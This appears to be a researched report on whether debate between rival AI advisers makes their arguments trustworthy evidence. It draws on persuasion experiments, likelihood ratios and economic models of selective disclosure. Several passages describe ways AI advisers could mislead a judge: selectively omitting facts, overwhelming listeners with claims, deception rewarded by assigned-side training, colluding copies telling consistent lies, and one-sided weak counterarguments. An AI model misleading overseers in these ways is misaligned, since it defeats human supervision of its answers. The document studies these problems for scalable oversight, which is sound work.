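# Does debate between rival AI advisers make their arguments trustworthy evidence?

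## What an argument from a far better arguer is worth as evidence

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer to accept. The judge is a person or a weaker AI model, and usually knows less about the question than the systems. OpenAI published the idea in 2018 as a way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. In this report, an adviser is a system that argues for an answer.

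Debate responds to a problem with having only one adviser. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to have an operation, and its argument convinces them to have it. If the system could have argued against the operation just as convincingly, their conviction is no guide to whether the operation is a good idea. They have learned which side the system took, and that helps only if they already had reason to trust it.

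### Evidence as a ratio

Probability theory has a standard measure of how much an observation bears on a claim. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its chance if the claim is false. With H for the claim and E for the observation:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way. Ratios above 1 favour the claim and ratios below 1 count against it. To update a belief, turn its probability into odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false) and multiply:

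odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

If an adviser convinces its listener 99% of the time when its claim is true and 95% of the time when its claim is false, the listener is only about 1.04 times as likely to be convinced by a true claim as by a false one (0.99/0.95). A listener who gave the claim a 30% chance beforehand started with odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.04 gives about 0.45, which is a probability of 31%. The listener may feel certain, but being convinced justifies an increase of only about one percentage point.

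A clumsier adviser that convinces people of 60% of its true claims and 20% of its false ones wins far fewer arguments, but its ratio is 3, so its successes should raise the same listener's confidence in a claim from 30% to 56%. The stronger adviser's failures are more informative than its successes. It fails 1% of the time when it is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, a ratio of 0.2, so a listener who remains unconvinced should lower their confidence from 30% to about 8%. Such failures occur in at most one conversation in twenty.

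In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander argues that people who know that false arguments sound as convincing to them as true ones should ignore how convincing an argument is and keep the belief they started with. But dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that making a convincing case is hard work. An arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it for many false claims, so success is at least some sign that the claim is true. The disagreement is about how much less often the arguer succeeds when it is wrong than when it is right. dkl9's defence of clever arguers also depends on their having ordinary resources. As an arguer's resources grow, it can make a convincing case for more false claims, and its success rate when wrong approaches its success rate when right.

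### Checkable facts, checkable reasoning and bare conviction

"A convincing argument" can mean three different things, and only one of them loses its value as the arguer improves.

Sometimes an argument convinces because it contains facts that the listener can check. For example, an adviser says that a contract has a cancellation clause on page 12, and the listener turns to page 12 and finds it. The adviser's eloquence can't change whether the clause is there, but a skilled adviser can still mislead with filtered evidence, by choosing which true facts to mention.

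An argument can also convince because the listener has followed the reasoning and verified each step. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for assigned answers to short questions in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as it will be on day 10. The answer is day 9, which anyone can confirm by doubling once. When the researchers told the model GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it gave up the position in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, it gave up a false position in only about 8% of conversations, so most of the falsehoods were far easier to maintain.

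All that remains is the fact that the listener was convinced, after hearing a good deal and checking little of it. Fluency, confidence and quantity can all convince a listener, and perhaps charm can too. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the only tactic in a model's opening message that predicted whether the listener would be persuaded, although they did not test whether the flattery was the cause. Factual claims that the listener could have checked but didn't also belong here, because they add to the listener's conviction in the same way whether they are true or false.

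### How persuasive current models are, and how much that is worth

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than any of these groups, and they raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as the canvassers did. But most of the effect on people's attitudes had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

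The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of claims it makes. An unconstrained AI system made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and debaters who had practised against it could then match it. Listeners could not sort through 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Their sense that an adviser had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the adviser's claims that were inaccurate.

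To judge how strong the evidence is when an argument persuades us, we need to know how often the arguer succeeds with true claims and how often with false ones. Two sets of experiments measured both rates. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to two-choice questions while a chat partner tried to steer them towards an assigned answer, right or wrong. The human persuaders were also paid for succeeding. Jones and colleagues used two-choice questions too, and in the conversations relevant here their adviser always opposed the listener's first answer.

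| Experiment | Adviser | Accepted when true | Accepted when false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Paid people | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| Jones and colleagues, confident listeners | GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Jones and colleagues, confident listeners | People | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Jones and colleagues, unsure listeners | GPT-4.5 | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |

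In both experiments that compared a model with people, the model was more persuasive, but its arguments were weaker evidence. The 0.9 in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from 1, and GPT-5 and people did not differ significantly in how much arguing for the truth helped them. The quiz ratios also make the advisers look more reliable than they were, because they include questions that people could have answered alone. Quiz takers with no chat partner got 70.2% right. With Claude, they got 82.4% right when it argued for the truth and 55.1% when it did not. That averages 68.8%, so listening to Claude was no better overall than having no chat partner.

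Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated that a model arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with listeners who were 90% confident in their first answer, but about one point with those who were 50% confident. This is a problem because people mostly consult an adviser about things they are unsure of.

Whether skill itself lowers the ratio is less settled. The human persuaders in this study did much better with true claims than with false ones mainly when they had to argue against their own answer (74% against 26%). When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to GPT-5's. The samples are small, but people's arguments may be more informative than models' partly because people are bad at defending what they don't believe.

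How strongly an argument convinces someone can also carry information that the mere fact of their being convinced does not. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and then had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. A version of the model without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But very large shifts were more common when the model argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The listeners' own judgments of quality did not help them tell which side was right, because they rated the arguments for the conspiracies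 as stronger.

In the same series of experiments, telling the standard model to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and left its success in debunking them about the same. An honest adviser's arguments are better evidence, but the listener has to know that the model was given the instruction and obeyed it.

### Debate and consultancy

The experiments so far resemble what the debate literature calls consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question the adviser before deciding. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used consultancy as a baseline in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The adviser defended the true answer in some sessions and the false answer in others.

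Debate adds a second adviser and makes the game zero-sum, so if the judge picks one adviser's answer, the other loses. In the version Carro and colleagues ran, two copies of the same model wrote three short turns each. They wrote at the same time, so neither could read the other's latest turn before writing its own.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, illustrates the idea with a question about the best place to go on holiday. One adviser, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. The judge cannot compare every destination, and Bali sounds good because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, a problem the judge had not thought of. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a statement the judge can assess correctly.

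The judge in this example can decide without becoming an expert on travel, because the debate narrows the dispute to something like passport processing times, which a person can look up. The verdict then depends on a checkable fact rather than on how persuasive the advisers are. This works only if the adviser with the better answer can expose the other's errors and the judge can recognise when it has, which is why so much of the theory concerns whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

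Debate restores the evidential value of argument if the judge's verdict has a likelihood ratio well above 1 without the judge having to trust either adviser beforehand. The judge should not need that trust, because people usually base it on a good track record, which is a fragile substitute for checking. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model gave four correct answers in a row, each confirmed by the researchers, and then argued against a correct answer the listener was confident in. It persuaded 67% of listeners to abandon that answer, while a model with four confirmed errors persuaded 21%. When the researchers withheld the confirmations, the reliable model persuaded 38% and the unreliable one 48%, a difference within chance. People needed outside feedback to tell a good adviser from a bad one, and once they trusted the good one, it could mislead them more easily.

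### From judge accuracy to the ratio

Experiments on debate usually report judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. Under two conditions this converts directly into a likelihood ratio. Let a question have two possible answers, A and B, equally likely to be correct, and let the judge make both kinds of error equally often. If judge accuracy is a, then the judge chooses A with probability a when A is correct, and with probability 1 − a when B is correct. A verdict for A therefore has the ratio

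a / (1 − a)

An accuracy of 90% gives a ratio of 9, and an accuracy of 60% gives 1.5. At 50%, the same as a coin toss, the ratio is 1.

Both conditions matter. If nine claims in ten are true, a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but the verdicts are worthless as evidence because the judge would accept false claims too. Uneven errors also make accuracy misleading. If a judge accepts 99% of true claims and 19% of false ones, with equal numbers of each, accuracy is again 90%. But an acceptance favours the claim's being true by only 5.2 to 1, while a rejection favours its being false by 81 to 1.

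The ratio also reflects what the judge already knew. Carro and colleagues recorded judges' answers before and after debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. If their errors were evenly spread, the ratio nearly doubled, from 0.7 to about 1.4, which is still weak evidence. In consultancy their accuracy did not improve. The AI model GPT-5.2, judging the same kind of debate, went from 84.9% to 90.4%, which on the same assumption raises the ratio from 5.6 to 9.4. Its verdicts after debate were much stronger evidence than the human judges' verdicts, but most of that strength was there before the debate.

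## How an opponent corrects for selective reporting of facts

The easiest case for debate is when advisers can leave facts out but cannot invent them. Economists call such facts verifiable evidence because the judge can check any fact an adviser presents. A lone adviser can still mislead the judge by presenting only some of the facts. The question is whether an opponent who chooses facts for the other side corrects the false impression.

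### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, illustrates the problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) with a "clever arguer", whose job is to talk you into buying a closed box. There could be a diamond inside, or the box could be empty. Everything the arguer says must be true, but the arguer is free to leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have one. If you raise your estimate every time you hear about such a sign, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make you believe anything. But if you ignore the signs, you throw away true and relevant facts.

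Yudkowsky's solution is to treat the speaker's choice to mention a fact as part of the evidence. The likelihood ratio is then calculated for the observation "an arguer who selects facts in this way told me about a blue stamp", which may be almost as likely if the box is empty as if it is full.

The Monty Hall problem shows that the same fact can support different conclusions, depending on the speaker's rule for revealing it. A game show has three doors with a prize behind one of them. You pick door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. Suppose the host always opens a door you did not pick that has no prize behind it, choosing at random if there are two. Then the host was certain to open door 2 if the prize is behind door 3, but only 50% likely to if it is behind door 1. The ratio is 2 in favour of door 3, so switching is better. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is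 behind it, the ratio is 1 and switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when your first choice was right, staying is better.

### Ten flips of a coin

Yudkowsky also gives an example with a biased coin, where we can calculate the ratios exactly. The coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. A speaker flips it ten times and tells you that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

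Each head is twice as likely with a heads-biased coin as with a tails-biased one, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is heads-biased and each tail halves them. But the judge also has to work out what the unreported flips were, which depends on the speaker's rule for choosing which flips to report.

| Speaker's rule | What the judge can infer | Likelihood ratio for heads bias | Probability of heads bias |
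|---|---|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 3 heads | 8 | 8/9 (89%) |
| Report three heads picked at random, if there are that many | At least 3 heads in ten flips | 1.4 | 59% |
| Report the first three heads | 3 heads and 6 tails | 1/8 | 1/9 (11%) |
| Report every head | 3 heads and 7 tails | 1/16 | 1/17 (6%) |

If the speaker reports every head, the seven flips it did not mention must have been tails. If it reports only the first three heads, flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 must have been tails, but flip 10 could have been heads or tails.

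A speaker who picks three heads at random most resembles an adviser with limited time and plenty of material. A heads-biased coin produces at least three heads in 99.7% of sets of ten flips, and a tails-biased coin in 70.1%, which gives the ratio of 1.4. With twenty flips to choose from, the ratio falls to 1.02, because the speaker can almost always find three heads whichever coin was flipped. So as a clever arguer's resources grow, its arguments become uninformative, even if everything it says is true.

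A listener who knew an adviser's rule for choosing which facts to report could correct for it. But the adviser has little reason to reveal the rule, and working it out may be impossible. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski argues that even an ideal reasoner cannot always update perfectly on both a statement and the fact that someone made it. To do so, the reasoner would have to know why the speaker made the statement, which in the worst case means knowing everything the speaker will say in the future.

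People have trouble with much simpler cases. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (2015), Esponda and Vespa describe a laboratory experiment designed so that anyone who understood selection could easily correct for it. Essentially none of the participants did so optimally, although their choices were far from random.

### Adding an opponent

Now suppose one adviser wants the judge to conclude that the coin favours heads, and another that it favours tails. Both have seen all ten flips. If there is no limit on what they can say, the heads adviser reports every head and the tails adviser reports every tail. The judge gets all ten flips and can add them up without knowing anything about the advisers' motives or rules. Courts rely on the same idea. As Yudkowsky describes the theory, every fact helps either the prosecution or the defence, so one of them will present it.

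A limit on length can eliminate this advantage. Suppose each adviser can show only three flips, picked at random from those that suit it. If both find three, the judge sees three heads and three tails, and the ratio is exactly 1. Knowing the advisers' rule doesn't help the judge, because both advisers can find three flips whenever there are between three and seven heads, which happens 70% of the time with either coin.

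The judge learns something only when an adviser runs out of facts to report. If the tails adviser can show only two tails, the other eight flips must have been heads. That gives a ratio of 64 in favour of a heads-biased coin.

The table below gives the accuracy of two kinds of judge. One knows how the advisers select which flips to report and allows for it. The other treats the reported flips as if nobody had selected them. Both guess at random when the evidence is evenly balanced.

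| Limit on each adviser | Judge | One adviser, for heads | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allows for selection | 86% | 86% |
| None | Takes facts at face value | 50% | 86% |
| Three flips | Allows for selection | 65% | 65% |
| Three flips | Takes facts at face value | 50% | 65% |

When judges take facts at face value, adding an opponent raises their accuracy from 50% to 86% if there is no limit on length. The likelihood ratio of a verdict therefore rises from 1 to about 6. With a three-flip limit, the ratio reaches only 1.8.

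The opponent does not improve the accuracy of a judge who already allows for selection. If advisers can report any number of flips, this judge can infer the tails from the flips the heads adviser leaves out. If they can report only three, the opponent mainly helps the judge know when to be confident. The judge can be almost certain when an adviser runs out of flips to report, which happens in 30% of debates, compared with 15% of cases with the heads adviser alone. In the remaining debates the judge can only guess, whereas the heads adviser alone would have left them 59% sure.

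The effect of a limit depends on how much evidence there is. With ten flips and a limit of five each, the judge loses no information, because either one adviser runs out of favourable flips or together they show all ten. With a hundred flips and a limit of three each, both advisers will almost always find three, so the judge will see the same tie whichever coin it is. A short debate is therefore least informative when both answers have plenty of evidence supporting them, even if the evidence as a whole clearly favours one.

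### When a judge needs competition

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) asked in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* whether competition between parties with verifiable evidence brings out everything relevant to a decision. They found that it depends on how sophisticated the judge is, what the judge already knows and how far the parties' interests conflict.

In their model, a party can be vague but cannot lie. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) describes the rule as letting each party name any set of possibilities that includes the true one. In the coin example, an adviser who has seen six heads may say "six heads" or "at least three heads", but not "seven heads".

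**A sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition.** When an adviser is vague, such a judge assumes whatever is worst for that adviser's case. If the heads adviser says "at least three heads", the judge assumes exactly three. If there were actually six, the adviser would weaken its case by being vague, so it proves there were six.

Staying silent fails for the same reason. Suppose the judge at first takes an adviser's silence to mean an average result of five heads. Any adviser with six or more will then speak up to get credit for them. Once those advisers speak, silence means five heads or fewer, so an adviser with exactly five does better by speaking too. This continues until silence can only mean that there were no heads. Economists call this unravelling. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out that it requires an adviser that can prove any true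 claim.

The judge also has to know which conclusion the adviser favours, in order to know what the worst case is. And they have to know what the adviser could have shown them. A judge who hears about three heads, but does not know whether the coin was flipped three times or thirty, cannot tell how many tails the adviser left out.

**Competition alone may not protect a less capable judge from selective reporting.** Rivals can both benefit from leaving out the same fact. For example, two builders bidding to replace a roof will each point out flaws in the other's plan, but neither has any reason to mention that the roof is sound. A homeowner who takes their claims at face value will choose the better plan for work the house does not need.

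**A judge can do without sophistication and knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.** Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the condition as requiring that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. The builders do not meet this condition, but the homeowner could meet it by also asking a surveyor who earns a bonus for every unnecessary repair avoided. An opponent must also know a fact to reveal it. Wikipedia's article *Paul Milgrom* adds that the parties must be equally well informed and must both have access to verifiable evidence.

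Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can also make up for a judge's limitations when the judge is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, the judge needs both competition and scepticism.

Other work on opposed parties is also encouraging. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out biased and treats selected evidence as a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, provided both sides choose to produce evidence. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020), the persuaders choose which tests to run instead of which known facts to reveal. If their rewards are zero-sum, then for typical preferences they reveal the truth in every equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy).

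A zero-sum debate between two answers, one of which must be right, meets the condition that someone wants the truth known. It may not meet it if both advisers are wrong. Yudkowsky considers two clever arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer when a diamond is in one of two boxes, and economic models by Shin and by Dewatripont and Tirole are even more favourable to opposed advocates. But Yudkowsky warns that real problems often have many sides. If the diamond is in a third box, the arguers for the first two have no reason to mention that box. Letting the judge reject both answers helps only if someone presents evidence against both.

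### Missing evidence and the cost of presenting it

Unravelling also breaks down if an adviser might have nothing to report. Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or not, and an adviser who recommends it has an 80% chance of knowing the result of a decisive trial. The adviser reveals a good result and pretends not to know about a bad one, so the adviser is silent 20% of the time if the drug works and always silent if it doesn't. Silence therefore has a ratio of 0.2 and lowers the probability that the drug works from 50% to 17%. An adviser who knows that the drug failed still prefers silence, because revealing the result would lower the probability to zero.

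An opponent with its own 80% chance of knowing the result would expose a failed trial 80% of the time. If both advisers are silent, the judge goes back to a 50% estimate that the drug works, because silence is now equally likely whether or not it does. The opponent makes it much harder to hide a bad result, but the judge still won't learn a result that neither adviser knows.

So far, we have assumed that advisers can present facts at no cost. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies what happens when presenting a fact does have a cost. In the model, each adviser may have a piece of evidence, which it can reveal or hide but cannot change. The advisers' pieces of evidence differ but bear on the same question. Without costs, each adviser reveals exactly what it would have revealed if it were the only one, so a second adviser adds information.

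If revealing evidence is costly, for instance because a firm has to pay lawyers to prepare documents, an adviser will withhold evidence that helps its side only a little. The judge cannot tell whether the adviser is hiding something bad or saving money, and so thinks less of its case than the withheld evidence warrants. But if someone else is also giving evidence, the silent adviser can expect that evidence to move the judge closer to the truth on average, at no expense to itself. This makes silence more attractive, so each adviser reveals less. Kartik and colleagues show that the judge can end up worse off with two advisers than with one, even if the advisers want opposite verdicts.

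The effect reverses if hiding evidence is what hurts the adviser, perhaps because auditors or whistleblowers might expose the omission. An additional adviser then encourages the others to reveal more, and the judge always benefits.

In a debate, a word limit works rather like a cost of disclosure, because space an adviser uses for one fact can't be used for another. A penalty for important omissions that later come to light is a cost of concealment. If the model carries over to AI advisers, adding such a penalty would make an opponent more useful.

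### From facts to arguments

The favourable results depend heavily on the advisers being unable to fake evidence. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) models two opposed parties who have the same information and can misreport it, but who lose more the further their reports are from the truth. Equilibria in which the judge learns the whole truth still exist, but Vaccari concludes that they are not plausible.

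Opposition helps even less when the judge can't verify anything. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) surveys models in which experts can say anything without penalty. In the standard model, a single expert whose interests conflict with the listener's never reveals everything, and one possible equilibrium is always that the listener treats all the expert's messages as meaningless. In a model by Krishna and Morgan, two perfectly informed experts speak in turn. The listener always gains from hearing both if they have opposing biases, but never learns everything.

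Arguments can fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on what the judge can check. A mathematical proof is verifiable evidence for a judge who can follow every step. To a judge who cannot, an invalid step may look like a valid one, so an adviser can fake a proof even though it could never fake a coin flip.

In the earlier example, one adviser points to a cancellation clause on page 12 of a contract, and its opponent points to page 30, which restricts cancellation to the first 30 days. The judge can look at both pages, so the opponent has corrected the omission, as it should in theory. But the advisers might then disagree about whether the 30 days began when the customer signed the contract or when the goods arrived. If the contract doesn't define the start date, the judge has all the facts and still has to decide which interpretation is better.

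Coin flips are unusually easy to combine because the judge knows how strongly each one counts and, since they are independent, can multiply their ratios. Facts in real disputes often overlap. A judge who takes ten newspaper articles about the same medical trial at face value may count them as ten separate pieces of evidence. An opponent can point out this mistake, but only by making an argument that the judge must be able to understand.

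Arguments cannot be added up. If one adviser gives five reasons for a conclusion and the other gives one reason against it, the single objection might show that all five reasons rest on the same false assumption, or it might be irrelevant. Someone who only counts arguments will get no closer to the truth by hearing both sides.

The judge in the coin example also knows that there were exactly ten flips, so the judge can draw conclusions from what the advisers leave out. But nobody knows how many arguments there are for and against a conclusion. If an adviser does not answer an objection, there may be no answer, or the adviser may have failed to find it. Yudkowsky lists "deep problems, and nonobvious answers" among the things that opposed arguers do not handle well.

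Even verifiable facts can overwhelm a judge if there are too many. Gentzkow and Kamenica implicitly assume that no party can drown out another with useless messages, as if the judge could process everything without effort. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people faced about 37 factual claims per conversation and could not do that. A strict word limit would reduce the number of claims, but it would also let each adviser show only its few most favorable facts, which is how the judge ended up with three heads and three tails.

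Selectively reported facts are still evidence, and Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to reject any evidence you dislike. If you already know your own side's best arguments, hearing a selective case for the other side gives you no reason to imagine further facts in your favour. Selective reporting is most dangerous when you are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side. People who consult an AI adviser that knows far more than they do are often in this position, and they would need an opponent to tell them what the adviser left out.

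## Rival advisers, free choice of side, and one adviser arguing every side

Someone who wants to know whether they can still cancel a contract could hear both sides in at least four ways. They could tell one adviser to argue that they can and another to argue that they can't. They could let two advisers choose their own answers and reward the one that does better. They could ask a single adviser to make the case for each answer. Or they could ask two advisers who disagree to work out together where the disagreement comes from. People call several of these "debate", but the advisers have a different aim in each, so the judge can draw different conclusions from each.

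| Arrangement | Who chooses an adviser's answer | The adviser's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | Whoever runs the debate | Get the judge to accept the assigned answer |
| Free choice | The adviser | Do better than its rival in the judge's opinion |
| One adviser for every side | Nobody, because it argues for every answer | Get a good rating for the whole reply |
| Joint resolution | The adviser, which may change its mind | Find the right answer with the other adviser |

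### Assigned sides

When advisers are assigned opposite sides, the judge always hears a disagreement. If exactly one of the two answers is right, one adviser has to defend the wrong one. When a coin toss decides who defends which answer, an adviser's position is no evidence of which answer is right, so the judge can learn only from the arguments.

The judge doesn't need to trust either adviser to be honest. But the verdict is only informative if the truth is easier to argue for and neither adviser is so skilled that it could win from either side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that language models were more persuasive when they had to defend the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. To keep the advisers evenly matched, OpenAI suggests using the same model for both.

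Even two copies of the same model may not argue equally well for both answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models often refuse to defend incorrect answers and argue better for what they already believe. A judge can tell what the model believes from a refusal or a half-hearted case, but this helps only if the belief is right.

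Training models on debates with assigned sides would also reward successful deception, because a model that has to defend a false answer can win only by misleading the judge.

### Why OpenAI lets advisers choose

In OpenAI's original proposal, each adviser states its own answer before the arguments begin, and both may give the same one. The judge then decides which adviser said the most useful true things. OpenAI's paper stresses that "no one is forced to lie", unlike in a court case or a debating competition. OpenAI hoped that both advisers would tell the truth and compete by explaining it well and catching details the other missed.

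Free choice also helps when neither obvious answer is right. In the earlier example of a diamond in a third box, an adviser that can choose its answer could win by naming that box.

In its own experiments, OpenAI nevertheless assigned one adviser to be honest and the other to lie. This tests whether an honest adviser can beat a liar. If it can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy and training should lead advisers to choose it. Assigning sides is also useful when people play the advisers, because if they could choose, both might tell the truth out of preference.

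If two advisers who are free to choose their answers give the same one, each has passed up the chance to win with a different answer. This is good evidence for the answer if the judge would have recognised a better one. But if the judge firmly believes something false, both advisers may do best by agreeing with it. Agreement between two copies of the same model may also be little better evidence than one copy's answer, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

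OpenAI rejects the idea of rewarding both advisers whenever both are honest, because the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty and the advisers could collude by telling lies that are consistent with each other.

An experiment in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate, in which one adviser chose its answer and an opponent defended the other, with a lone adviser that chose its own answer. On questions about a text that the judge could not see, judges were more accurate with the lone adviser. On other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well either way, and weaker judges did worse with debate. But when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer, a weak judge was much more accurate if it also heard an opponent.

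These results make sense if the adviser is usually right, because its choice is then strong evidence and a judge who defers to it will do well. The opponent is useful when deferring would be a mistake, but the judge doesn't know in advance when that is. Lone advisers were also more misleading when they had chosen a wrong answer themselves than when the researchers had assigned them one. This may be because a capable model makes mistakes mainly on questions where the wrong answer looks right.

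### One adviser arguing every side

Asking one adviser for the arguments on every side is simple and can bring out facts that a one-sided case would omit. In the contract example, the adviser might mention both the cancellation clause and the restriction on it. The judge can check both, but not whether the adviser tried equally hard to find arguments for each answer.

In the previous section's example of ten coin flips, two rivals could each show up to three flips, and the judge learned most when one of them ran out. A single adviser that presents both sides can pretend to run out. Suppose there were five heads and five tails, which is no evidence either way. An adviser that wants the judge to conclude that the coin favours heads can show three heads and only two tails, whereas a rival arguing for tails would have shown a third. Every flip the single adviser shows is real, but a judge who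 assumes there was no third tail will infer eight heads and be 98% sure that the coin favours heads.

With arguments, an adviser can do the same thing less obviously. It can give its best argument for one answer and an argument with an obvious weakness for the other, perhaps without intending to. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. They were instructed to be fair and objective, but their judgments still favoured the side they worked for. AI advisers may not share this bias.

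The judge can therefore learn from the balance of the arguments only as far as they trust the adviser to be even-handed. Without that trust, a stronger case for one answer may show only which answer the adviser prefers.

Debate's advantage comes from rewarding each case separately, not from using two different models. OpenAI even suggests letting each adviser see the other's internal activity, so that in effect one agent competes against itself. An adviser that makes a weak case in a debate is penalized by losing, whereas a single adviser with one reward for its whole reply may lose nothing by making one side weaker, unless the judge notices.

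### The economic argument for separate advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) make a related argument about effort in *Advocates*. They ask why courts and governments rely on people who each promote one interest when an impartial investigator could look into everything. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain the model clearly in *Sequential Advocacy*.

Suppose a council can widen a road, close it to cars or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to widen it, a good reason to close it, both or neither. The council should make a change if there is evidence for only that change, and leave the road alone if there is evidence for both or neither. It can't observe how hard an investigator works or write a contract that pays for evidence, so it has to base the investigator's pay on its final decision.

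If a single investigator finds one reason to widen the road and another to close it, the two reasons cancel out and the council leaves the road alone, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator who is paid more when the council changes the road will therefore stop after the first discovery. One who is paid more when the council leaves it alone will stop if they have found nothing so far, because a discovery could only reduce their pay. No payment scheme that pays the same for either change can get the investigator to complete both searches every time.

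Hiring two investigators solves the problem. Say each search takes $240 worth of effort and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. The council promises one investigator $1,000 if it widens the road and the other $1,000 if it closes the road. Each collects the money if they find evidence and their rival does not, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. Each investigator's expected pay is $240, just enough to cover the effort, and the council gets both searches.

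Beniers and colleagues add that if one investigator finds evidence early, the other can no longer get the change they want and can at best cancel out that evidence. The second investigator will then give up unless the council also pays for cancelling it out. It is cheaper to have them work in turn and decide what to pay the second after seeing what the first found. A zero-sum debate similarly rewards refutation, because an adviser that refutes its rival wins even if it has no strong case of its own.

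### What advocacy costs

The argument for advocates assumes that they can't forge or conceal evidence. Even then, one advocate may find evidence for a change while the other misses equally good evidence for the opposite change. The council then acts when it should have done nothing, a mistake that Beniers and colleagues call extremism. If advocates can hide what they find, further problems arise.

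Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, compares court-appointed experts with experts hired by the two parties. Suppose both parties are equally likely to be in the right, each of two experts has an 80% chance of finding evidence, and the evidence points the right way 80% of the time. In Kim's model, a court that hears directly from both experts would decide correctly 79% of the time. If each party hires one expert and hides unfavourable findings, accuracy falls to 74%. The difference comes entirely from cases where only one expert finds evidence and the party who hired that expert hides it.

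Kim also finds an advantage for advocacy, because parties will sometimes pay for an expert when a court would not think it worth the cost. If two copies of an AI model have read the same material, each should be able to reveal what the other leaves out. The problem in Kim's model returns if each adviser does its own research.

Advocates can also mislead a judge by presenting extremes. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that relies on the most favourable evidence from each side with a neutral investigator who takes an average. If four builders price a repair at $10,000 and a fifth at $30,000, the midpoint of the extremes is $20,000 but the average is $14,000. In their model, neither procedure is always better, because the parties have better information than the investigator.

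Another problem arises when the parties agree on the evidence but interpret it differently. According to *Adversarial Decision Making*, a party may choose an interpretation further from the most likely one because it gains more if it wins, even though it will win less often. An AI adviser doesn't have this motive if it gets the same reward for every win, however extreme its answer.

Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, model parties who can exaggerate at a cost. Emons and Fluet, too, find that neither procedure is always better. But parties who decide for themselves whether to testify exaggerate less than a single party whom the judge orders to testify.

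### What to conclude when neither side proves its case

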